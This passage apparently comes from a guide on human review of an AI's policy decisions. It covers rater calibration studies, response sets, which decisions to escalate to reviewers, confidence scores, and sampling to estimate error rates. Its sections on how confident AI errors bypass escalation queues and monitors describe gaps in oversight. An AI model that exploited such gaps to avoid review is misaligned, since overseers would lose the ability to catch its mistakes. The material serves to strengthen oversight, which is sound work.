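Training made the students' ratings nearly identical to each other but only somewhat closer to those of the experienced raters. The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant on just two of the six items. One item was whether the people who measured the outcomes knew which treatment each patient had received. The trained students' kappa with each other on this item was 1.00, which on its own would have made it look like the most trustworthy part of their work, but their kappa with the experienced raters was only 0.41.

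Even the gain in accuracy may be smaller than it looks, because the person who trained the students was one of the two who set the reference answers. The students may have learned that person's habits along with the correct method. With two people in each group, some of the difference could also come from the individuals rather than the training.

The experiment also suggests a limit to adjudication. The untrained pair discussed every disagreement and still agreed poorly with the experienced raters on some items. da Costa and colleagues conclude that discussion within a pair makes its answers more accurate, but not enough for different research groups to reach acceptable agreement.

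### Food inspectors who worked in pairs

*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports the largest trial of calibration, which took place in restaurants. Daniel Ho, who also led the study of the veterans' appeals board, worked with the health department for Seattle and King County, which randomly assigned half of its food safety inspectors to peer review for 16 weeks while the rest worked as before.

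The inspectors in the peer review group visited restaurants with a colleague one day a week. Under the ground rules published by AFDO (2020), an association of food and drug officials, each pair worked in an area that neither inspector normally covered and took turns to lead. The two inspectors scored violations separately, then compared results. At weekly meetings, the group discussed the parts of the health code that had caused the most trouble, and the department wrote guidance on them.

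Restaurant inspectors who had seen the same kitchen at the same moment disagreed 60% of the time. In one restaurant, two inspectors watched staff make Caesar salad dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite it. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, report that inspectors often cited different items of the code even when they agreed on the risks, which suggests that many of the disagreements were about the code rather than the danger.

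Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors from the two groups carried out alone. This was a proper test because they were ruling on fresh cases with no colleague watching. Peer review raised the number of violations that inspectors recorded by 17% to 19%. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had rarely cited anyone, so inspectors in the peer-review group also became more alike in how often they cited violations.

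More violations could mean that inspections were better or just stricter, with inspectors writing up trivial faults, and the trial had no correct answers to check the findings against. There are signs that inspectors did learn from each other. One with 18 years' experience routinely asked delis to take their meat slicers apart, because a slicer can look spotless and still be dirty inside, and colleagues picked up the habit. Ho also quotes an inspector who said that seeing others work "helped highlight where my weaknesses are".

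Inspectors still differed substantially after the trial, so when the county introduced public restaurant ratings, it compared each restaurant only with others in its postal area, which the same inspector had probably visited. Inspectors recorded fewer critical violations once the ratings were public, apparently because a citation now harmed the business more. The department now holds peer reviews every month or two, which seems wise if such pressures can undo the effects of training.

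### Training against known answers

Employers and medical schools have long studied a method called frame-of-reference training. A trainer explains what each level of performance looks like. Trainees then score examples and learn how far their scores were from the correct ones, which experts set in advance. An ordinary calibration session may have no correct scores set in advance, so the group can agree on any score.

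In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) combined over four times as many studies as a 1994 review and found that frame-of-reference training makes raters more accurate. In *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 36 physical therapists, none of whom had examined students before, to two 90-minute online training sessions or to studying the scoring guide alone. The trained group's scores were closer to the correct ones both after the training and at a follow-up.

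Training does not always make examiners more accurate. The review *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes a study by Weitz and colleagues in which 21 doctors scored videos of medical students examining patients. Some of the doctors had first attended a 90-minute workshop, where they scored four videos and discussed them. The workshop made no measurable difference to their accuracy but made them stricter.

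*Rater training* reports another experiment that helps to explain the mixed results. It tested the parts of a course separately, against a more rigorous control group than earlier studies had used. Practice made raters more accurate, and feedback on the practice made them more accurate still. The lesson about standards increased agreement among raters but made them no more accurate than practice alone did.

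A team checking an AI therefore has reason to spend less of the session on discussion and more on practice with answers. The policy's owner could rule on 20 requests beforehand. The reviewers could then rule on the same requests one at a time, seeing the owner's ruling and reasons after each. Another 20 requests that the owner has already ruled on, mixed into the fresh set without telling the reviewers, would show whether accuracy had improved along with agreement.

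### Three psychiatrists and one scoring guide

The case against training reviewers to agree rests on the idea that experts can fully understand a task and still disagree. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on how doctors should observe trainees, makes a mild version of this argument. It recommends training observers in common standards, but also notes that their personal emphases can be useful if they rest on good evidence. For example, an expert in interviewing patients may notice things in an interview that an observer who kept to the common standards would miss.

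Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. They recruited three psychiatrists to score 360 AI responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. The psychiatrists did not know which of four models had written each response. Before scoring, they attended a 90-minute calibration session, where they went through the scoring guide, practised on other examples and discussed their differences. Each then scored every response alone, from 1 to 5, on eight factors.

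The alpha of −0.203 that Caban cites comes from this study. The researchers mainly used the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses. For a single rater, it ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a response stated the AI's limits) to 0.295 for active listening. Values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. Krippendorff's alpha was negative on four factors, though only slightly on the two that measured potential harm. The −0.203 was for boundaries, which the researchers list under quality although it bears directly on safety.

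#### What the boundaries scores show

One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries. Expert A gave scores from 3 to 5, and C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, Expert C said that a response earned high marks only if it explicitly told the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A said it was enough that the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

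A steady gap between the psychiatrists' scores is enough to make alpha negative, even if they did not rank the responses in opposite orders. If one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2, they differ on every response, while two scores drawn at random from the whole pool differ only about half the time. Observed disagreement is then about twice what chance predicts, so alpha is about 1 − 2, or −1. The two raters have set the pass mark in different places without contradicting each other about which responses are better.

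Reviewers also disagreed most where mistakes could do the most harm. Their scores differed from the panel's average by 0.60 of a point on responses that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on responses about attention deficit disorder. That gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

Averaging the psychiatrists' scores would not recover a shared standard. By the usual formula, about 32 psychiatrists would have to score each response for their average score on boundaries to reach a reliability of 0.75, which counts as excellent. That average would be stable, but it would be a compromise between different standards and might not match the standard of any psychiatrist in the group.

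#### Whether more training would have helped

Jafari and colleagues doubt that reviewers should be trained to agree, for three reasons. First, the psychiatrists had already had a calibration session. Second, the interviews showed that they understood the guide but differed in their clinical philosophies. A looked first for harm, B asked whether the response would lead someone to seek help, and C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. Third, adjudication assumes that discussion can find a correct answer, but as B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Any agreement gained from longer sessions might only have reflected how readily the three conformed.

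These are good reasons not to force a consensus about what makes a response good, but they are less convincing about boundaries. The guide could have answered one plain boundary question that came up in the interviews, whether a response must say that it comes from an AI. If a company's policy required such a statement, A could apply the requirement without adopting C's philosophy. Jafari and colleagues didn't test a revised guide, and they acknowledge that further calibration might resolve some differences. Each psychiatrist also scored each response only once, so the study can't show how consistently a psychiatrist would score the same response twice.

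An organisation that writes its own policy can therefore settle more disagreements than the psychiatrists could. Its decision establishes what the policy requires, which is all a reviewer of policy decisions needs to know, but not that the policy is right. If a report shows only the high agreement after the decision, readers won't learn that, say, two out of three experts had thought the policy unsafe.

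### Letting reviewers mark every reasonable ruling

Sometimes a reviewer finds both "permit" and "refuse" reasonable, but a form that accepts only one answer can't record that. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this format forced choice. They propose letting reviewers mark every ruling they find reasonable, which produces a set of answers called a response set.

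Suppose five reviewers consider a request. Two think that only "permit" is reasonable, and three think that either ruling is. If each reviewer must choose one ruling and the three refuse when in doubt, three refuse and two permit. The reference decision is then "refuse", and an AI that permits the request is marked wrong, even though all five reviewers would have accepted "permit" and only three would have accepted "refuse".

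The same problem can make a team choose the wrong system. Suppose that, of 100 requests, 60 are clearly acceptable, 10 are clear violations, and 30 could reasonably go either way. The reviewers are told to pick one ruling, and they permit all 30. System A gets all 70 clear requests right and refuses the 30 doubtful ones. System B permits the doubtful ones but misses five clear violations and refuses five clearly acceptable requests.

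| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the reviewers' forced choice | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Gives a ruling the reviewers found reasonable | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

Forced choice favours System B, although B made ten decisions that nobody would defend and A made none. A company might still prefer B because it is more generous in doubtful cases. But then the company should write into the policy that doubtful requests are to be approved, which would give those 30 requests a right answer.

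Real reviewers will mark different sets of rulings as reasonable, so Guerdan and colleagues compare the AI with the whole distribution. In the example with five reviewers, "permit" scores 100% and "refuse" 60%. The team asks the AI the same question several times, lets it mark every ruling it finds reasonable, and checks how close its percentages are to the reviewers'. To turn percentages into decisions, somebody must also choose a cut-off, such as refusing a request if at least half the reviewers find refusal reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, calls this cut-off a matter of policy. It determines how much weight to give a minority who see a danger.

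They tested the approach on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Models selected with standard validation, which many teams use without thinking about it, performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. This happened because people and models resolve doubt differently when they have to pick one answer, as System A and the reviewers did.

The method can separate real differences in how people read a task from lapses of attention and from arbitrary choices between two acceptable answers. Forced choice mixes the three together. The earlier version separates them mathematically by assuming that all raters are equally prone to lapses and resolve doubt in the same way. A panel with one cautious and one lenient member would break the second assumption, so collecting response sets directly is safer than inferring them from forced choices.

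A two-label form needs only a third option, "either is reasonable", and an instruction to use it whenever it applies. Suppose the expert in the worked example with 200 requests would have chosen it for 6 of the AI's 14 wrong refusals and 1 of its 4 missed violations. The AI then made 11 indefensible decisions instead of 18, and 94.5% of its decisions were reasonable. The team should report both this figure and the 91% agreement.

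Response sets have weaknesses too. A tired reviewer can choose "either" to avoid thinking, which makes every AI look better. To check for this, the team should include some clear cases and see whether the reviewer commits to an answer. The measure also can't detect arbitrary treatment. If an AI refused every second doubtful request, each ruling would be reasonable, but users with nearly identical requests would get different answers.

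### When training moves the measurement

Meta largely attributed the rise in nudity and violence it measured in the third quarter of 2025 to reviewer training, and it reported a similar rise the next quarter. It estimated that adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram had risen by roughly half, from 0.06–0.07% of content views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta said the figure "appeared to increase" because it had improved reviewer training and workflows during the quarter, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

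The explanation is plausible, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. In the restaurant trial, Ho could attribute the rise in violations to training because half the inspectors had carried on as before. Meta reported no such comparison group. If both things changed at once, users may also have seen somewhat more nudity.

Having the newly trained reviewers relabel the earlier sample blind would separate the effect of the training from a real change in the violation rate. Suppose each sample had 100,000 views, and reviewers labelled 65 as violating in the earlier sample and 100 in the later one. If relabelling raises the 65 to 95, then 30 of the 35 extra violations come from the training and about 5 from a real change.

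A calibration session can change an AI's measured accuracy if it leads reviewers to read the rule more strictly or more leniently. Training may still be worthwhile, since the new reading may be the correct one. But teams should report every error rate with the version of the guidance that reviewers used, and compare two systems only under the same version.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

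Whether to train reviewers depends on why they disagree. The rule may be unclear, a reviewer may be careless, or the reviewers may hold conflicting values. A team can usually identify the cause with a few simple tests.

| Test | Unclear rule | Careless reviewer | Conflict of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer rules on some of the same cases weeks later, without seeing the first rulings | Wavers on doubtful cases only | Contradicts earlier rulings, even on easy cases | Gives the same rulings for the same reasons |
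| The reviewer explains the ruling | Reads a word differently or assumes a missing fact | Overlooks or misstates something in the file | Accepts the facts but weighs the harms differently |
| The team maps the disagreements | They cluster around one clause | They are scattered | One reviewer is steadily stricter on one kind of case |
| Reviewers get clearer text and fresh cases | Agreement rises | Little changes | Reviewers may comply but still object to the rule |

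No single row is conclusive. A steady gap can also come from an unclear word, as with the psychiatrists' boundaries scores, or from a general habit of strictness or leniency, as with the two outlying experts in the EU AI Act study. The last test is the most informative because it involves changing something and observing the result.

#### An unclear rule

The team should first work out whether context or a clear definition is missing. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which give too little context to know what someone means, from vague ones, where nobody has properly defined a concept. A request for a fake bank email is ambiguous if the file doesn't show who is asking or why. A policy against "harmful deception" is vague if it doesn't explain which deceptions are harmful.

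More facts can resolve ambiguity if the system can obtain them. If it can't, the policy should tell reviewers and the AI what to assume. Vague wording needs a definition and examples on either side of the line. In both cases the team should test the new text on fresh requests, ideally with a reviewer who missed the session, because wording that was clear to everyone there may confuse people who weren't.

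#### A careless reviewer

A clearer rule won't help here. The reviewer may need more time, a shorter shift, or practice with immediate feedback. If the mistakes continue, the team can replace the reviewer and have someone else rule on the affected cases. It should set the standard for removal in advance and base it on contradictions or missed facts. Removing whoever disagrees most would also raise agreement, but that person may be the only one who has read the rule correctly.

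#### A conflict of values

This question should go to whoever owns the policy, because reviewers can't settle it by further discussion and the most persuasive of them has no authority to settle it for users. It helps to ask each reviewer separately what the rule requires and what it ought to require. If they agree on what it requires and disagree only about what it ought to require, they can all apply the rule as written, and the team can send their objections to the policy's owner.

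If the owner leaves the question open, the team should keep the experts' rulings separate. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they begin, then recording that approach with each score. Suppose an AI matches a safety-first psychiatrist on 95% of responses and a psychiatrist with stricter views on disclosure on 60%. The average, 77.5%, doesn't describe its agreement with either psychiatrist, but the company can see from the separate figures whose standard it would be adopting. The choice of experts also matters, because a panel made up only of psychiatrists leaves out other groups' standards. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and peer support workers may judge these responses differently.

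## Which decisions to send to reviewers: uncertain, novel or random

Experts can review only a small share of an AI's decisions, so a team has to choose which ones to send them. The team should look where errors are most common if it wants to correct them, but it also has to review decisions that look safe if it wants to estimate how many errors there are.

Suppose the AI in the worked example gives a confidence score with each of its 10,000 decisions, and that these are its true error rates:

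| Confidence | Decisions | Share wrong | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,500 | 36% | 540 |
| High | 8,500 | 4% | 340 |
| All | 10,000 | 8.8% | 880 |

A reviewer who checks 200 low-confidence decisions will find about 72 errors, compared with about 18 in 200 random decisions. But a team that reviews only low-confidence decisions will miss 340 of the 880 errors, however many reviewers it hires, and it won't know how many it missed.

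### When a review is worth its cost

Escalation means sending a case from the AI to a human reviewer. The classic rule for it comes from Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which dealt with pattern-recognition systems that may decline to give an answer. As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains, such a system should abstain when the expected cost of deciding is higher than the cost of abstaining. If all errors are equally bad, the team should escalate a decision when

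probability of error > cost of a review / cost of an error

Suppose a review costs $2 and a wrong decision does $20 of harm, so the threshold for review is a 10% chance of error. Reviewing all 1,500 low-confidence decisions costs $3,000 and prevents up to $10,800 of harm. Reviewing the other 8,500 would cost $17,000 to prevent $6,800 of harm, so under Chow's rule they are not reviewed and their 340 errors go uncorrected.

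The threshold for sending a decision to reviewers should differ between permissions and refusals if their errors do different amounts of harm. If a review costs $2, a missed violation costs $100 and a wrong refusal costs $20, the team should escalate a permission when the chance of a violation is above 2%, and a refusal when the chance of a mistake is above 10%.

A team may price errors without counting everyone they harm. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) used a cost threshold for content moderation. It priced a review by the reviewer's time and an error by the customers a company would expect to lose, so a review cost about 64% as much as an error. Under Chow's rule, a review would then be justified only if the decision had at least a 64% chance of being wrong. (The paper's own formula counts an error as a cost when missed and as a saving when caught, which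 halves the threshold to 32%.) Both thresholds are high because the price of an error excludes harm to anyone who isn't a customer.

Chow's rule also assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when they contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A team could set one threshold for refusals and another for permissions, and adjust each based on how often reviewers find mistakes.

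#### Uncertain cases as training examples

Uncertain cases are also useful for improving a system. Lewis and Gale introduced uncertainty sampling in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (1994). A person labels the few examples a classifier is least sure about, the classifier learns from them, and the cycle repeats. They tested it on news headlines in ten rare categories, each covering fewer than 1 in 200 headlines. Random sampling works badly for such categories, because 500 random texts will often contain no example of a category that covers 1 text in 1,000. Uncertainty sampling needed up to 500 times fewer labels to train an equally good classifier.

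A team could use the same method to find requests worth discussing in a calibration session or adding to the guidance as examples. It shouldn't use these requests to measure accuracy, because the method picks the cases that are hardest for the system.

### Whether the reviewer would do better

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each review, but reviewers make mistakes too. Learning to defer accounts for those mistakes. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes it as training a system to minimise the sum of the machine's loss on the cases it keeps and the human's loss on the cases it passes on. The system therefore learns which cases people handle better, as well as which ones are difficult for it.

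Suppose reviewers rule on the low-confidence requests without seeing the AI's answers and get 20% of them wrong. Replacing the AI's 1,500 decisions with theirs reduces the errors from 540 to 300. If the same reviewers get 5% of the high-confidence requests wrong, replacing the AI's decisions on those requests raises the errors from 340 to 425. An AI may also be unsure about a post in a dialect that no available reviewer speaks, and sending that post to reviewers would achieve little.

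To learn this, the team needs cases that have the AI's ruling, the reviewer's ruling and a trustworthy answer. Without the trustworthy answer, the team can't tell which ruling is right when the two differ.

#### Limited reviewers

Reviewers also have limited time. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) note that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. They say platforms typically estimate how harmful a post is, remove it if the estimate is above one fixed threshold, keep it if the estimate is below another, and send anything in between to human reviewers.

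They object that fixed thresholds ignore how busy the reviewers are, so posts pile up at some times and reviewers have too little to do at others. They also object that the thresholds use only the average harm of a type of post, although types with the same average can vary a great deal.

For example, suppose half the posts of one type do 1 unit of harm and half do 1 unit of good. The average is zero, so the type is borderline, and an AI that treats all these posts alike loses 0.5 units per post compared with perfect decisions. In another type, 90% of posts do 2 units of good and 10% do 10 units of harm. The average is 0.8 units of good, so the AI keeps them all, but it loses 1 unit per post by keeping the harmful 10%. Reviewing the second type prevents twice as much harm, although the first looks more uncertain.

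Lykouris and Weng's algorithm admits a post to the queue if the loss that a review would prevent exceeds the estimated loss from making other posts wait. It estimates the loss from waiting using the number of similar posts already in the queue. In their simulations, the algorithm did substantially better than methods that ignored congestion.

They also address a problem with any escalation system. The AI learns only from posts that people review, so if it wrongly treats a type of post as harmless, those posts never reach a reviewer and the mistake goes uncorrected. A second version of the algorithm gives priority to some posts whose labels would help the AI decide future cases, with at most one of these waiting at a time. Their mathematical model assumes that a human reviewer is always right, which is a much bigger assumption for a disputed rule than for a clear one.

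### Where confidence scores come from

All these methods need an estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong. There are four common sources:

- **Stated confidence.** The model writes a number, such as "85% sure". This works with any model.
- **Token probability.** A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gives "refuse" 0.92 and "permit" 0.08, its confidence in refusing is 0.92. Some companies don't let customers see these numbers.
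- **Repeated runs.** The team asks the same model the same question ten times. If it refuses eight times, its confidence is 80%.
- **Disagreement.** Several models rule on the case, or one model does so under several sets of instructions, and the team counts the votes.

A model can have accurate token probabilities and inaccurate stated confidence, or the reverse, so *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that every study should report which source of confidence it tested.

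A confidence score can be good in two ways. Confidence calibration, which is unrelated to calibration sessions, is how closely the score matches the share of right answers. Of decisions made with 90% confidence, 90% should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups decisions into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of decisions in each band.

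Escalation depends more on ranking, that is, on whether wrong decisions get lower confidence scores than right ones. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score that ranks no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. An AI that reported 91% confidence in every decision and was right 91% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its scores to pick cases for review.

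### How far to trust the scores

Models are usually too confident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that AI judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were right. Small models can be especially bad at stating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), when simply asked for a percentage, instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

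The most useful test for policy decisions is *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), in which models decided whether to flag about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for every model, but token probability ranked the errors better than either stated confidence or agreement between repeated runs.

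Hu corrected much of the overconfidence with temperature scaling, which shrinks all of a model's scores towards 50% by an amount fitted to labelled examples. With a temperature of 3, a score of 99% becomes 82% and a score of 90% becomes 68%. The method reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but did not change the ranking, so a reviewer with time for 200 cases would receive the same 200 as before.

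How much a review queue helped depended on the model:

| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate after removing the least confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |

OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors of the six models, yet it missed 54% of the harmful items and was wrong on a quarter of its most confident decisions. These are fairly small models from 2024, and real moderation involves far fewer harmful items, so the error rates won't apply to current systems. But a team can't choose a model because it is well calibrated and assume that an escalation queue will catch its mistakes.

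Newer models show the same split between accuracy and calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and guessing among four options while stating 25% each time gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer's 0.105, but five models did worse than guessing. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The questions covered mental arithmetic, spatial puzzles and obscure facts, so a team would have to repeat the test on its own policy.

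A strong model's confidence is somewhat useful even on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling open conjectures, then try 87 that it gave at least a 50% chance. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714.

Better confidence scores may be possible. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting that activity so that the stated confidence followed this information greatly reduced the calibration error. Making this adjustment requires access to a model's internals, which most companies that rent a model through the internet don't have.

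#### Disagreement between AI agents

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tested whether disagreement between AI agents predicts disagreement between people. They had five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano rule on 1,000 comments from a hate speech dataset and told each copy to stress something different: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. They then tried to pick out the quarter of comments on which human annotators had disagreed most.

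| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence of one agent | 0.61 |
| Ten repeated runs of one agent | 0.64 |
| Split of the five agents' votes | 0.66 |
| Votes combined with similarity of the agents' reasons | 0.72 |

People disagreed most when the agents gave similar reasons but reached different rulings. Comparing reasons lost its advantage when all five agents had the same instructions, so running more copies would not have helped.

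Fewer than four of the five agents agreed on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so a team that followed the method literally and escalated every such split would send about three-quarters of the comments to people. People also disagreed more about the comments that the researchers considered safest to automate, where the agents agreed for similar reasons, than about those where the agents agreed for different reasons. Average disagreement was 0.59 in the first group and 0.34 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1, though the first group had only 41 comments. The method is better suited to finding rules that reasonably allow more than one ruling than to finding the AI's mistakes, because the comments that divide people aren't necessarily the ones the AI gets wrong.

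Bachar and colleagues let the model give a reason for its uncertainty. Besides "yes" and "no", it could answer that the evidence was inconclusive or that the policy's definition was unclear. They propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with unclear definitions to prompt changes to the policy, so that reviewers don't have to rule repeatedly on a question that only the policy's owner can settle.

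### Escalation with a guarantee

A team can set its threshold from tested results instead of taking the scores at face value. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method for AI judges that choose the better of two texts:

1. People label a random sample of cases, about 500 in most of the experiments.
2. The team sets a very high confidence threshold and counts the AI's errors among the labelled cases above it.
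3. From that count, it calculates an upper limit on the AI's true error rate above the threshold.
4. It lowers the threshold in small steps for as long as the upper limit stays within the target, and keeps the last threshold that passed.

The team chooses a maximum error rate, alpha, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, delta. With probability at least 1 − delta, the AI will then agree with people on at least 1 − alpha of the cases above the threshold. If alpha and delta are both 10% and 200 labelled cases lie above the threshold, the AI may be wrong on at most 14 of them, or 7%. With 15 errors, the true error rate could too easily be above 10%.

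Cases below the confidence threshold go to a stronger model, and if the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. On chatbot answers, with a target of 85% agreement, the system judged 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever the model's own probability was above 85% met the target in only 0.1% of trials.

Jung and colleagues also needed a better confidence score, because GPT-4's own scores were too high. They showed the model a few examples labelled by one person, repeated this for five people, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This roughly halved the calibration error. People also disagreed more on the cases where the system gave no verdict. They sided with the majority 82% of the time on those cases and 90% on the rest.

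The guarantee depends on the labelled cases coming from the same source as the future ones. Jung and colleagues tested a change of source by labelling answers from some chatbots and then judging answers from others, and the method still met its targets over 90% of the time. A new clause in a policy or a new kind of fraud would be a bigger change. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a later method that searches the web before abstaining on a case, relies on the same assumption.

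Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average. A random sample of 500 decisions from the worked example would include about 425 high-confidence ones, of which about 17 would be wrong. The team could then correctly promise at least 94% agreement on the decisions it automates. But the 340 confident errors would remain, and all of them could affect people who write in the same language.

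### Novel cases

A case can be novel because it is unlike anything the AI or its reviewers have seen, because no precedent covers its deciding fact, or because the rule has changed. Each kind has to be detected in a different way.

To find cases unlike past ones, a team can use a language model to turn each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that requests with similar meanings have similar numbers. A new request's novelty score is its distance from the nearest request that experts have already reviewed. A request written as a poem might score high even if it asks for the same bank email as before, and so might a harmless request in a language the company has just begun to support.

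Sending reviewers the highest-scoring cases can waste reviews, because the top 50 may be near-copies of each other or garbled text. Clustering avoids some of this by grouping similar requests, so that reviewers see only a few from each group. Coverage sampling picks the request farthest from every reviewed case, counts it as reviewed, recalculates the distances and repeats, so the second choice is far from the first as well as from all the old cases.

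Measuring a request's distance from past requests can miss one that no precedent covers. Someone might ask for a fake bank email in familiar words but add that an AI agent will send it automatically to a list of customers. The text is close to many past requests, but nobody has ruled on who is responsible in that situation. One way to find such cases is to have the AI cite the precedent it relied on, and to send the decision to reviewers if it has none or if a second model finds an important difference between the precedent and the new request.

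Distance from earlier cases does not detect a change in the rule. If the policy begins to allow practice emails that contain no working link, new requests will look the same as before, but some of the right answers will be different. The team should record which version of the rule the AI applied, and treat every decision under a changed clause as novel until experts have reviewed enough of them.

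#### Why a novel case can receive high confidence

An AI may be confident about unfamiliar cases even when it is wrong. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an AI that learns to tell cats from dogs. All the dogs in its training pictures are black, and all the cats are white or brown. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the AI learns to use colour and ignores noses and whiskers. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

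The score measures how well the picture fits the pattern the AI has learned, not whether the pattern applies to this kind of picture. An AI that enforces a policy could make the same mistake if every harmful request in the examples it learned from contained rude or threatening language. It would then permit a polite request for help with fraud with high confidence.

Lakkaraju and colleagues call such confident errors "unknown unknowns" and developed a way to search for them. The method relies on the errors having a shared cause, so that they cluster. The program groups cases with similar features and similar confidence, then has a person check one case from each group. For each later review, it picks the group with the highest sum of the error rate found so far and a bonus that is larger for groups with few reviews. It therefore returns to groups with many errors without dropping the others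 too early.

In the test with cats and dogs, the program kept choosing pictures from a group of white chihuahuas until none were left, and chose few of the white cats, which the AI could already recognize. On these pictures it found errors more efficiently than random selection, selecting the cases with the lowest confidence, or either of two methods that selected cases far from the training data. Those two methods did worse even though they had access to the training data and the program did not.

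The experimental conditions favoured the method. In most of the experiments, the researchers created the blind spots by removing whole groups from the training data, and they counted any prediction above 65% confidence as confident. The classifiers were also much simpler than a language model. The method should still work for policy decisions if the errors cluster, but it can't find isolated mistakes any faster than random selection.

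Later tests show that language models also make confident errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined a system that accepts a cheap AI judge's confident verdicts and passes the others to a stronger model. When they judged prose without a reference answer, all the language models tested performed close to chance but were still confident. The stronger model can't correct confident errors in such a system because it never receives those cases.

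Hu's study shows that a system can do badly when it meets a rule it wasn't built for. ShieldGemma, a moderation model whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items in the benchmarks. The four moderation models were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose ones, so good calibration did not protect against gaps in coverage.

Precedents may make a model's confidence a better guide to its accuracy. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), giving a model earlier decisions reduced the gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 12.2 to 5.4 percentage points in one comparison. But in the same benchmark, confidence often failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. A team also can't use this method for novel cases that have no precedents.

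### Sampling to estimate the error rate

Only a sample that can include any decision will show how many confident errors there are. This doesn't mean that every decision needs the same chance of selection. The team can divide the decisions into groups, or strata, draw at random within each, and combine the results:

error rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂

Here W is a group's share of all decisions and p is the error rate that reviewers find in its sample. With n reviews in each group, the standard error is

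√(W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The table shows what to expect from different ways of spending 200 reviews in the worked example.

| Method | Low-confidence reviews | High-confidence reviews | Errors found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain cases only | 200 | 0 | 72 | No estimate possible |
| Simple random sample | about 30 | about 170 | 18 | 2.0 points |
| Equal split | 100 | 100 | 40 | 1.8 points |
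| Best split for estimation | 60 | 140 | 27 | 1.7 points |

The best split sends about 70% of the reviews to the group in which the AI is confident. Only 4% of those decisions are wrong, but the group contains 85% of all decisions, so a small mistake in estimating its error rate greatly affects the overall estimate. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the number of reviews in each group should be proportional to W√(p(1 − p)), where W is the group's share of all decisions and p is its error rate. This gives 0.15 × 0.48 = 0.072 for the low-confidence group and 0.85 × 0.196 = 0.167 for the confident group.

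This split is as precise as a simple random sample of about 280 decisions. The team needs rough error rates to calculate the split, but last month's figures are good enough. An equal split is nearly as precise and finds 13 more errors, so a team that wants to find errors as well as get a precise estimate might prefer it.

#### Weighting the results

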